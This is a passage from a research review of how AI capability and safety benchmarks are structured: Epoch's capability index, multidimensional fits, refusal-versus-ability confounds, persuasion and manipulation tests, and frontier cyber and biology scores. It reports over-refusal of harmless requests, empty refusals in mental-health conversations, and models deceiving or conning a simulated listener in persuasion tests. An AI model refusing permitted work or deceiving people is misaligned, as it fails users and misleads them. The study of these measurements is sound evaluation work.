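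Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs, for example between knowledge and coding. After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative. However, the calculation itself produces negative correlations. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's remainders must add up to about zero, and a high remainder on one benchmark means lower ones on others. With five benchmarks, the remaining correlations should average about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs, and they actually average −0.24. When Krakauer subtracted only the time trend, all ten correlations were positive.

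The remainders for MATH and GPQA Diamond go together, as do those for GSM8K and HumanEval. This pattern may still reflect a small difference between hard reasoning and routine execution.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the general factor into a scale for comparing models. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks as inputs to the index. Few models have been tested on most of them, so the method links benchmarks through models tested on more than one. If those models do much worse on a new benchmark than on an old one, the new benchmark gets a higher difficulty. Epoch can then compare a model tested only on the new benchmark with one tested only on the old benchmark.

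*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

Expected score = F(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. This is the two-parameter model from item response theory, except that it treats a whole benchmark as one task and predicts a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. Epoch estimates all the values together from the scores, without using release dates or computing power, then rescales them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI, and Epoch publishes a 90% interval with each value.

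The formula assumes that each model has a single capability. If a model does better than expected on coding and worse on mathematics, the formula treats both differences as noise. So the index can't show by itself that capability has one dimension. To test that, researchers have to check whether these differences follow a pattern.

As in any two-parameter model, the curves for different benchmarks can cross. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI is an earlier version of ARC-AGI-2.

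| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

If the threshold on both benchmarks is a score of 30%, models should cross it first on WeirdML, at an ECI of about 135, and then on ARC-AGI, at about 141. If the threshold is 60%, they should cross it first on ARC-AGI, at about 147, and then on WeirdML, at about 150. So the order depends on where the thresholds are set, even when a single capability explains every score.

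### What the index leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the ECI's data to look for patterns beyond the single scale. The first component accounts for about half the variation and gives broadly similar positive weights to many benchmarks, from science questions to coding.

Half is much less than the 75% or 90% in other studies, probably because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and include video, games and operating a computer. The ECI can still predict benchmark scores very well because its predictions also account for some benchmarks being harder than others. A principal component analysis subtracts each benchmark's average first, so it tests only how well one dimension explains the differences between models.

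The second component was barely larger than random data would produce. These benchmarks had the largest weights on it:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |
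| VPCT | Visual reasoning about physics | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |

The five models that scored highest on this component were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch calls the component "Claudiness". Among models at the same general level of capability, Claude models were better at working as agents, and OpenAI's models were better at vision and advanced mathematics.

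The pattern could partly come from missing data. Epoch filled each gap using the five models with the most similar scores, and a Claude model's closest matches may often be other Claude models. If so, the procedure would have made Claude models look more alike than they are.

A later analysis found a similar pattern with a different method. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* calculates an index for one field, such as mathematics or software engineering. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a mathematics ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. In Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude score higher on the software index than on the general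 one, and lower on the mathematics index. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since it was less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The general index includes almost no cyber benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 for its cyber index. A high general ECI is therefore only indirect evidence of hacking ability. Epoch also cautions against using the domain indices to compare long-term progress in different fields. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150 on every index, so the indices would show equal progress between those two releases even if models had improved much faster at hacking than at mathematics.

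### Tests of different skills rank models alike

Another way to look for separate abilities is to check whether tests of the same skill rank models more similarly than tests of different skills do. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared the rankings from each pair of benchmarks for the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, 0.68 for pairs in different categories and 0.73 for all pairs.

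If scores follow a normal distribution, these figures imply that two benchmarks from the same category would put a random pair of models in opposite orders about 20% of the time, and two from different categories about 25% of the time. So most disagreements between benchmarks come from chance or from features of the individual benchmarks, not from differences between categories.

The gap of 0.11 could still matter at a threshold. In a bifactor model with one specific factor for each category, correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 would imply a general loading of 0.82 and a specific loading of 0.33. If a developer set a threshold one standard deviation above average ability in one category but measured the general factor instead, about 23% of the models above the threshold would appear to be below it. This estimate is rough because some pairs of benchmarks share as few as five models.

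*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, with 53 models. Its capability benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, comprehension and summarisation. Apart from summarisation, two benchmarks of different skills often ranked the models as similarly as two benchmarks of the same skill.

They also checked this with individual answers. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them with the one-parameter IRT model, once using a single ability for both benchmarks and once using a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the fitted formula gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

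| Pair of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge | 0.011 |

Separating reasoning from knowledge helped less than separating reasoning benchmarks from each other, so the two labels don't seem to mark distinct abilities. The overall findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

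Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the general factor before comparing skills. A strong general factor makes all the rankings similar and could hide smaller differences between skills. To save computing power, they also left out benchmarks that require more than one exchange with the model. This excluded agent tasks, where Epoch found the clearest departure from a single dimension.

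### A fit with four abilities

In September 2026, researchers published an extension of the ECI that gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. They used the compensatory formula from multidimensional IRT, in which abilities add up, and set a minimum score for each benchmark to allow for guessing. The test-takers were AI models and nine groups of people, ranging from average adults to committees of experts. The researchers named each ability after the benchmarks that depend on it most:

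| Ability | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP Chemistry and Biology, GPQA's science questions, FrontierMath |
| Agentic capabilities | GBAEval, Remote Labor Index, SWE-Bench Pro |
| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ and other old question-answering tests |

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. The fit groups it with ordinary science tests, so it seems to measure general scientific knowledge rather than a separate ability related to weapons. The fit assigns the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance projects, to a different ability. If dangerous capabilities divide in the same way, a model could approach a biology threshold that depends on knowledge well before an autonomy threshold that depends on long tasks, or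 the reverse. But the two groups of benchmarks also differ in format, and the split could come from the difference between answering questions and carrying out projects.

The legacy ability may not be a distinct skill. It could simply reflect which models were available when the old tests were in use. Testers last ran the eight benchmarks that define it most clearly on models from mid-2024 or earlier, many of which already scored about 90%.

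A statistical model with four abilities predicted scores far better than a model with one. It scored about 1,000 points better, with an uncertainty of 33, in leave-one-out cross-validation, which estimates how well a model would predict each score without having seen it.

The data were too thin to determine the four abilities without help. Only 6% of the table had scores, or about six per test-taker, and repeated runs found different sets of abilities. The researchers therefore added two assumptions:

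- *Order among people.* An expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist at everything, and a committee is at least as good as any of its members.
- *Progress within a family.* Each new release in a series, such as Claude Opus, is probably better than the last, though the data can override this.

With only the assumption about people, the runs still split between two sets of abilities. With both assumptions, they all produced the same set, and prediction improved by about 107 points over the version with neither. The runs split again with three abilities instead of four, even with both assumptions.

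Even in the final version, four of the ten runs reached a second solution. It has the same four abilities and fits the scores equally well, but it places the groups of people and 18 older or smaller models differently, mainly on agentic capabilities. In the other six runs, the best models reached the level of a skilled generalist at agent tasks around September 2026 and would surpass a committee of experts by mid-2027. In the four runs with the second solution, they were already close to surpassing every group of people. The positions of the leading models hardly changed, so the uncertainty is about human ability. This matters for tiers defined by comparison with people, such as OpenAI's, which refers to a mid-career engineer.

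The researchers also tried the conjunctive formula, in which a test-taker needs every ability at once, but the calculation never settled on stable estimates. A compromise between the two formulas worked only under heavy constraints and made worse predictions.

This is weak evidence that dangerous tasks are compensatory, because a benchmark score is an average over many questions. If half the questions in a test need only biology and the other half need only coding, the average will rise with either ability, even though neither can make up for the other on any single question. Researchers would need results for individual tasks to find out whether a task needs several abilities at once.

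### How much of the structure comes from people

Including people in the data can create a dimension that doesn't exist among AI models. Suppose four models score 30, 50, 70 and 90 on a science test and 10, 20, 30 and 40 on visual puzzles. The two tests correlate perfectly, so one ability explains all the scores. If we add two groups of people, one scoring 30 on science and 90 on the puzzles and the other scoring 40 and 95, the correlation falls to −0.28. Any good fit now needs a second ability, even though the four models' scores still correlate perfectly.

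The real data show this pattern. Most people find ARC-AGI and VPCT easy, while AI models have done poorly on them. On the biology part of WMDP, experts score 61% and the best model scores 88%. The best models are behind every group of people except average adults on fluid intelligence but ahead of every group on scientific knowledge, and no single index could produce both rankings.

The gain of 1,000 points therefore overstates how much a single index misses among AI models. The one-ability version in that comparison had to cover people as well as models, including on the benchmarks that people find easy. When the researchers built a single index outside that comparison, they left out eight of those benchmarks.

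Some of the structure would probably remain if people were removed from the data. Epoch's principal component analysis included only AI models, and it also separated agent tasks from advanced mathematics and vision. Haznitrama and colleagues gave visual puzzles to ten models, and the scores correlated with ARC-AGI-2 scores but not with the general average, which is consistent with a separate fluid ability. The division between agentic work and scientific knowledge therefore has some independent support, while the evidence for a fluid ability among models alone comes from very small samples. A direct test would fit the same formula to the models only and compare how well versions with one, two, three and four abilities predict held-out scores.

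### An index without a natural unit

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nothing in the data guarantees that 10 ECI points mean the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, because the distances between models depend on the curve that Epoch chose. A developer who treated any model 10 points below a threshold as safe would be assuming that they do.

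Under a logistic curve with a slope of 1, raising a benchmark score from 50% to 88% takes about 2 units of capability, and so does raising it from 88% to 98%. If expected scores instead rose in a straight line, the first improvement would take almost four times as much capability as the second. We can't determine from the scores which is right. According to the essay, the *Rosetta Stone* paper tried both a logistic curve and a straight line with a floor and a ceiling, which explained 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores, respectively.

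The essay adds that the logistic curve is doubtful for at least some benchmarks. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve, the method would become something like Mokken scaling and would give only the order of the models.

Epoch AI partly concedes this in its *FAQ*, which calls absolute ECI values "meaningless by themselves" but maintains that the scale is linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Epoch also accepts that other things we care about may not be linear in ECI. When it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. At that rate, a gain of 10 points would mean tasks about four times as long, so whether progress looks steady or accelerating depends on which scale you use.

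A threshold needs a reliable order but not equal units, so this objection alone does little to weaken the case for using an index as a trigger. The essay's related point that the general scale depends on which benchmarks people have built is more serious, because it affects the order too. If testers add several hard coding benchmarks, a model that is unusually good at coding will rise on the scale, even though neither it nor its competitors have changed. The essay suggests that a similar effect may explain part of the faster progress that the ECI shows from 2024, when many new reasoning benchmarks arrived at about the same time as models trained to reason.

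Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that converts an ECI value into an expected score. A developer could use these curves to describe a threshold as a set of scores on particular tests. However, the curves describe a typical model at each level, and a model with an unusual profile can do noticeably better than its general ECI predicts, as a Claude model can on software tasks.

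## Tests of harmful compliance and persuasion: ability mixed with willingness

General benchmarks mostly consist of tasks that developers have no reason to train a model to refuse, though refusals occasionally occur. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a test built on 610 conversations about mental health, Claude Opus 5 returned empty refusals to ten conversations and Claude Fable 5 to three. These responses scored near or below zero, but excluding them raised the two models' overall scores only slightly.

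Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so a low score on a test of dangerous behaviour can mean that a model lacks the ability or that it declined to use it. A factor analysis of such scores may therefore find dimensions of refusal training rather than of capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) uses capability for what a system can do and propensity for what it tends to do. The propensity that matters most here is willingness, which means only how often a model attempts a task it has been asked to do and implies nothing about feelings or motives.

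### Two reasons for a low score

For a single task, the two combine like this:

Chance of a pass = chance of trying × chance of success when trying

To score on a task, a model must be both willing to attempt it and able to complete it. Suppose model P attempts 20% of a set of biology tasks and succeeds at 90% of those, while model Q attempts 90% and succeeds at 20% of those. Both score 18%. If someone finds a way around the refusals, and the tasks that P declined are no harder than the rest, P's score will rise to 90%, while Q's can't rise much above 20%.

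Refusals can also hide a shared ability. Here are four invented models that are each equally good at biology and cyber. None refuses cyber tasks, but the two strongest refuse some biology tasks:

| Model | Ability in both domains | Biology tasks attempted | Biology score | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 60% | 50% | 30% | 60% |
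| 4 | 80% | 10% | 8% | 80% |

The abilities correlate perfectly, but the scores correlate at −0.43, as if models had to trade one domain off against the other.

Refusals can also cause the opposite error, making unrelated abilities look like one scale. Suppose biology and cyber ability are unrelated in a set of 200 models, and half the models are able to pass the test in each domain. If 100 of the models refuse everything dangerous, they fail both tests. The other 100 split evenly among the four possible results, so 50 models pass each test and 25 pass both. The refusals alone raise Loevinger's H from 0 to 0.33, which is enough for a weak scale by Mokken's rule.

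Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, measured the problem in AI agents that operate a phone. They collected 700 moments at which the next tap could do harm, for example by approving a payment that the user hadn't authorised. At each one, an agent could take a safe action, take an unsafe action, or do nothing useful, such as tapping the wrong part of the screen. These are the results for four of the eight agents:

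| Agent | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% |

A test that recorded only whether harm occurred would rate AutoGLM 9B harmless in 90.5% of cases, slightly ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. But AutoGLM 9B chose the safe action in only 19% of cases, and most of the time it couldn't operate the phone. Across all eight agents, the share of moments at which an agent did something relevant correlated at 0.91 with its success on ordinary phone tasks, while the share of those relevant actions that were safe correlated at only about 0.24 with that success. Eight agents are too few for precise figures, but the two correlations are very different.

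The same separation seems to hold for knowledge of dangerous subjects. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemistry and biology, separately measuring hazardous knowledge, resistance to repeated attempts to extract help, and how usable the harmful content was when a model complied. Correlations between the three measures were only 0.33 to 0.56, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance. Knowledge rose over time in every developer's series of releases, but resistance rose in only some. With twelve models, though, even a correlation of 0.56 has a 95% interval from about zero to 0.86, so the measures could be much more closely linked than these results suggest.

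### One refusal score or several on HarmBench

HarmBench is the clearest example of a safety test whose number of dimensions researchers have studied. Stewart and colleagues analysed HarmBench results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Two language models had graded each response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it the safest grade. A pass therefore usually means a refusal, so a high score is good, unlike a high score on a dangerous-capability suite. Models passed 67% of the 398 usable requests. They passed 92% to 94% on the leaderboard's three other sets of harmful requests, which left too little variation to analyse.

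The researchers hid a fifth of the results and predicted them with different IRT formulas. Predicting a 67% chance of a pass every time would give a log-loss of 0.63, and lower is better:

| Fitted formula | Dimensions | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 1 | 0.470 |
| 1PL | 1 | 0.330 |
| 3PL | 1 | 0.322 |
| Exploratory 2PL | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| 2PL with three named factors | 3 | 0.258 |
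| 2PL with seven harm domains | 7 | 0.255 |

The three named factors correspond to direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The seven domains are HarmBench's own categories, which include cybercrime, chemical or biological harm, and misinformation.

The figure of 0.470 makes a single dimension look worse than it is. The 2PL becomes the 1PL if every request has the same discrimination, so its best fit to the same data can't be worse than the 1PL's. Yet the 2PL's fit was worse by nearly 8,000 points of −2 ln L, which suggests that the fitting procedure missed a better solution. It is fairer to compare the best one-dimensional formula, at 0.322, with the three factors, at 0.258. Moving from the first to the second raises the typical probability given to the actual result from 72% to 77%.

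Much of the improvement comes from the copyright requests. A model can pass one of these by declining it or by not having memorised the text, so these 100 requests mix ability with willingness more than the rest do. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, separating direct from contextual requests lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278, which raised the typical probability by about one percentage point. This small improvement appeared in all five random splits of the data, so it is probably real. It may be overstated, though, because the one-dimensional formula in this comparison was the 2PL, which had fitted so badly before.

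The correlations between factors show the same pattern. Refusing direct requests and refusing contextual ones correlate at 0.785. Copyright correlates less with both, at 0.451 and 0.603. In the fit with seven domains, copyright correlates with the others at 0.34 to 0.64, while the rest mostly correlate with each other at about 0.65 to 0.85.

Cybercrime and chemical or biological harm both belong to that second group. The study gives only a range for the whole group, so the correlation between these two domains is probably between 0.65 and 0.85. If refusal tendencies follow a normal distribution, that means 18% to 27% of models would be stricter than the median in one domain and laxer than the median in the other, so a developer couldn't safely use refusals of weapons requests to judge refusals of hacking requests.

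The seven domains predict hardly any better than the three kinds of request. The subject of a request may still matter, because both groupings separate copyright from everything else, and that separation may account for most of the gain in prediction.

Stewart and colleagues also checked whether OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall refusal score refused the same requests. Average pass rates were close, at 87% for 21 OpenAI models and 89% for 11 Anthropic models. But on 13 of the 398 requests, similarly scoring models from the two companies differed by more than chance would explain. That number fell to one when they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, and to two, both about cybercrime, when they matched by harm domain.

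So a single score can make developers look inconsistent when they mainly differ in which kinds of request their models refuse. However, the drop from 13 is partly a result of the method. If one company's models refuse more cyber requests, a separate cyber score already includes that difference, so comparing models with the same cyber score hides it. The two cybercrime requests that remain are therefore harder to explain by a general difference in cyber refusals than the eleven that disappeared. The newest models in the sample, such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, and refusal training may have changed since then.

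### Opposite ends of one dimension

A model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones that merely sound harmful, which researchers call over-refusal. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* includes tests of both among its eight benchmarks. Its authors fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, which gave every model eight ability estimates, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results:

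| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | Poor (RMSEA 0.32) |
| 2 | 69% | Below the usual standard (CFI 0.88) |
| 3 | 77% | Acceptable by one index (CFI 0.97) |

The first of the three factors is refusal strictness. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, correlate at 0.89. Both correlate negatively (between −0.67 and −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful.

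A single dimension can produce a strong negative correlation, so the correlation alone is not evidence of two. If models differed only in strictness, strict models would do well on HarmBench and badly on OR-Bench-Hard, and one number would predict both scores. The item-level analysis fits this reading, since even with a single dimension, HarmBench had a loading of 0.92 and OR-Bench-Hard had a loading of −0.64.

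But averaging tests that reward opposite behavior produces a poor measure. HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard have an average correlation of −0.18 when OR-Bench-Hard is scored in the usual way, and 0.78 when it is reversed so that all three reward strictness. The reversed combination measures strictness well, but it doesn't measure safety, because a model that refuses everything would get the best score.

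Refusal strictness thus differs from capability. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the chance of success rises steadily with capability, whereas some tasks require a propensity to lie within a range. A model meant to refuse dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones must be neither too strict nor too lenient, so its strictness has no obvious place on a ladder of tiers.

The other two factors are harder to interpret. One groups TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, with Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests. The researchers call this factor truthfulness, and its correlation with refusal strictness is only 0.01. The other, which they call contextual harm, groups AdvBench (harmful instructions) with Health-ORSC (borderline health questions) and has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only two of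 the eight benchmarks for which a program scores responses by searching for set phrases, so the factor could partly reflect this scoring method.

The researchers treat only the first two dimensions as firmly established. They fitted MIRT formulas directly to the 5,055 questions and predicted all the answers of models left out of the fit. The average log-loss per answer was 0.416 with one dimension, 0.394 with two, 0.384 with three and 0.380 with four, while BIC was lowest with two dimensions.

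### Safety tests that follow general capability

Desai and colleagues covered a wider range of safety tests, 39 in all, including tests of bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests with the same label often ranked models differently. Treating two benchmarks with the same label as measuring separate abilities improved the prediction of individual answers by an average of 0.032 AUC for safety benchmarks, compared with 0.012 for capability benchmarks.

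The largest gain, 0.062, came from pairing a refusal test with an over-refusal test. This fits with the negative correlations on OR-Bench-Hard, but it is weaker evidence for separate dimensions than it looks. The shared-ability formula assumes that more ability raises the score on both tests, so it can't represent a single dimension that raises one score and lowers the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of the privacy and unsafe-behaviour tests for this reason when comparing them with capability benchmarks. Reversing the over-refusal scores might have removed much of the gain.

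Some safety tests mostly measured capability. Models' rankings on the tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour matched their rankings on capability benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other tests with the same label. For example, one question in the bias test BBQ mentions that a woman and a man both go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there is no way to tell, and a model can miss it through prejudice or careless reasoning.

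The unsafe-behaviour group matters most for capability tiers because it includes WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to weapons. A model that answers more WMDP questions correctly counts as less safe, so better general knowledge is enough to make a model look more dangerous. After the researchers reversed the scores, separating the group from capability benchmarks added only 0.016 AUC, close to the 0.012 gain within capability. The 0.016 figure isn't specific to WMDP, since it also covers tests of flattery and power-seeking answers. But it agrees with the four-ability extension of the ECI, in which WMDP's chemistry and biology questions grouped with ordinary science tests.

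A test's format can affect how it ranks models more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject label did. A multiple-choice refusal test, for instance, produced rankings closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of open-ended refusal tests. But all the tests graded by a language model were refusal tests, and all but one of the refusal tests were graded that way, so the apparent effect of format may be an effect of willingness.

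### Persuasion rankings that barely agree

Persuasion tests show most directly how refusals can change a ranking of abilities. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models. In most of the tests, the model tries to persuade another language model, which was always GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that changed nothing.

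One test, a debate game, gave unreliable results. The other eight ranked the models very differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.25. Measurement error can't explain this, since each of the eight gave consistent results when the researchers split its items in half. The tests also differed in how closely they followed general capability, which the researchers measured with one benchmark of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions:

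| Test | What the model has to do | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for an opinion | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify preferring one argument to another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the other party to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
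| Benign Request | Talk someone into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the other party of a falsehood | −0.57 |

More capable models score lower on False Claim because they more often decline to deceive, rather than because they are worse at deceiving. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of the paragraphs where it was asked to support it. Claude Fable 5.1 either refused or corrected the claim 84% of the time. When the researchers counted only paragraphs that supported the claim, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded with 91% of them, compared with a median of 63% for all models, and the test's average correlation with the other seven rose from −0.26 to 0.38.

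These corrected figures also have a weakness, because each model in effect chose which paragraphs to write. GPT-5.6 Sol may have supported the false claims that were easiest to make believable. Its 91% covers about a third of its paragraphs and could overstate how it would do on the rest.

Removing only open refusals and empty responses from all eight tests raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of this increase came from removing Claude Fable 5.1's result on MakeMeSay, where it came last because it refused to play at all. The increase probably understates the effect of willingness, because the researchers measured indirect refusals only for False Claim.

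Ability probably explains much of the remaining agreement. The five tests of ordinary persuasion (Subjective Opinion to Benign Request, excluding MakeMeSay) had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other. The three manipulation tests averaged 0.03 with each other and 0.06 with the rest. Dementaviciute and colleagues found that this contrast shrank by about two thirds when they either adjusted for general capability or left out refusals. It was also no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the eighteen groupings they had tried. Claude Fable 5.1 came first or second on four of the five ordinary persuasion tests and last or second-last on all three manipulation tests.

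The tests agreed least on the order of the strongest models, which matters most for safety policies. The average correlation between tests was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers, and 0.00 among the five larger models they reached through developers' servers. Five models is a very small sample, and a narrow range of general ability lowers correlations even when the tests measure the same thing. Still, a developer comparing leading models could easily get a different order from one persuasion test than from another.

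### What carries over to capability tiers

HarmBench and the other refusal tests measure how models respond to harmful requests, while a tier normally describes what a model could do if it complied. How strictly a model refuses can vary independently of what it knows about biology. The several dimensions of HarmBench are therefore not evidence that biology and cyber abilities diverge, just as a single dimension of refusal would not have been evidence that they rise together.

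The few results that come closer to measuring ability support a shared dimension. Scores on WMDP follow much the same pattern as scores on general science questions, and False Claim ranks models roughly by capability when only genuine attempts are counted. But WMDP measures knowledge, not whether a model can guide someone through a procedure, and False Claim uses only one listener, which is also a language model. Neither gives much evidence of how a model would do on a hacking task or a long research project.

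Refusal results are more useful for judging safeguards. A developer whose model has reached a biology threshold needs to know whether the deployed model refuses biological requests, and an average over all kinds of harm is a poor substitute. The correlations on HarmBench are high enough to suggest that a generally strict model will be fairly strict about weapons, but not high enough to make testing for it unnecessary. Developers also can't assume that safeguards improve with capability, because Jin and colleagues found that knowledge rose in every series of models while resistance diverged.

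Some tiers do include disposition. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on whether a model could plausibly carry out sabotage, and judging that requires considering what the model tends to do unprompted. Refusal tests are weak evidence here too, because they measure how a model responds to harmful requests from users, not what it does on its own initiative.

To place a model in a tier based on ability, testers need scores that refusals affect as little as possible. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can test models before the final stage of safety training, which outside researchers usually can't do. Outside testers can at least record each response as a success, a failed attempt, or a refusal, counting a correction or a deliberate change of subject as a refusal. They can then put bounds on the true success rate. If a model succeeds on 30 of 100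 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50, its ability on the whole set is between 30% and 80%. These results wouldn't show whether the model had crossed a 60% threshold.

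## Cyber, biology, autonomy and AI research: test results and the order of crossing

Developers can measure ability with less interference from refusals than outside testers usually can. For its hardest biology tests, OpenAI runs a "helpful-only" version of the model, trained not to refuse. For easier tests, it reports both the recorded score and one that counts every refusal as correct. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra got 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, or 90% with refusals counted as correct. The indicative threshold is 80%, so the model's true ability could be above or below it.

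OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 2026, and rated it at a different level in each of the company's three domains: Critical in cyber, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. These ratings alone don't rule out a single scale of danger, because OpenAI may have set its cyber thresholds lower than the others. Test scores can help separate differences in ability from differences in thresholds.

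### GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor

OpenAI compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Two outside organisations also tested both: Irregular, a security laboratory, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. These are some of the results:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber | Break into real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |
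| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code (four attempts) | 69% | 99% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 5% | 45% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Answer questions about pathogens | 67% | 66% |
| WCB | Answer biology questions | 68% | 62% |
| AAV capsid packaging | Predict which variants of a viral shell will assemble (correlation) | 0.53 | 0.53 |
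| SHP2 | Predict how mutations change a protein's function (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| ReproBAIT | Rebuild biological AI models from published papers | 69% | 83% |

Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on all four cyber tests. In biology, it did better on two tests, worse on one and about the same on two. Astra also scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. Each question describes a laboratory experiment, and the model has to pick out every true statement about it. On OpenAI's set of 322 such questions, 36 expert virologists averaged 22%.

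A developer who had tested only knowledge of pathogens would have missed the jump in hacking ability. The small falls in biology are less certain. SecureBio leaves out the questions that a model refuses, and OpenAI reports that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some biology tests. The two models may therefore have answered different questions, which could explain the six-point drop on WCB.

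Neither the subject nor the format of a test is enough to predict where a new model will have improved. In biology, Astra improved at rebuilding AI models, a long task with tools, but not at answering questions about pathogens. The four-ability extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index also separated agentic work from scientific knowledge. But the score didn't change on the viral-shell test, which also gives the model a computer, programming tools and web search. In cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51% and Astra 52% on Irregular's short tests of evading detection.

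To test AI research ability, OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but still below the indicative threshold for High.

### Ranking more than two models

Two models from one company can't show whether models rank in the same order across domains. In an older study, *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used 26 chat models to examine whether tests presented as measures of safety really measured general capability. They standardised the models' scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks and used the first principal component, which explained 71% of the variation, as the capability score. They then scored every safety test so that a higher number meant a safer model, and calculated each test's rank correlation with the capability score.

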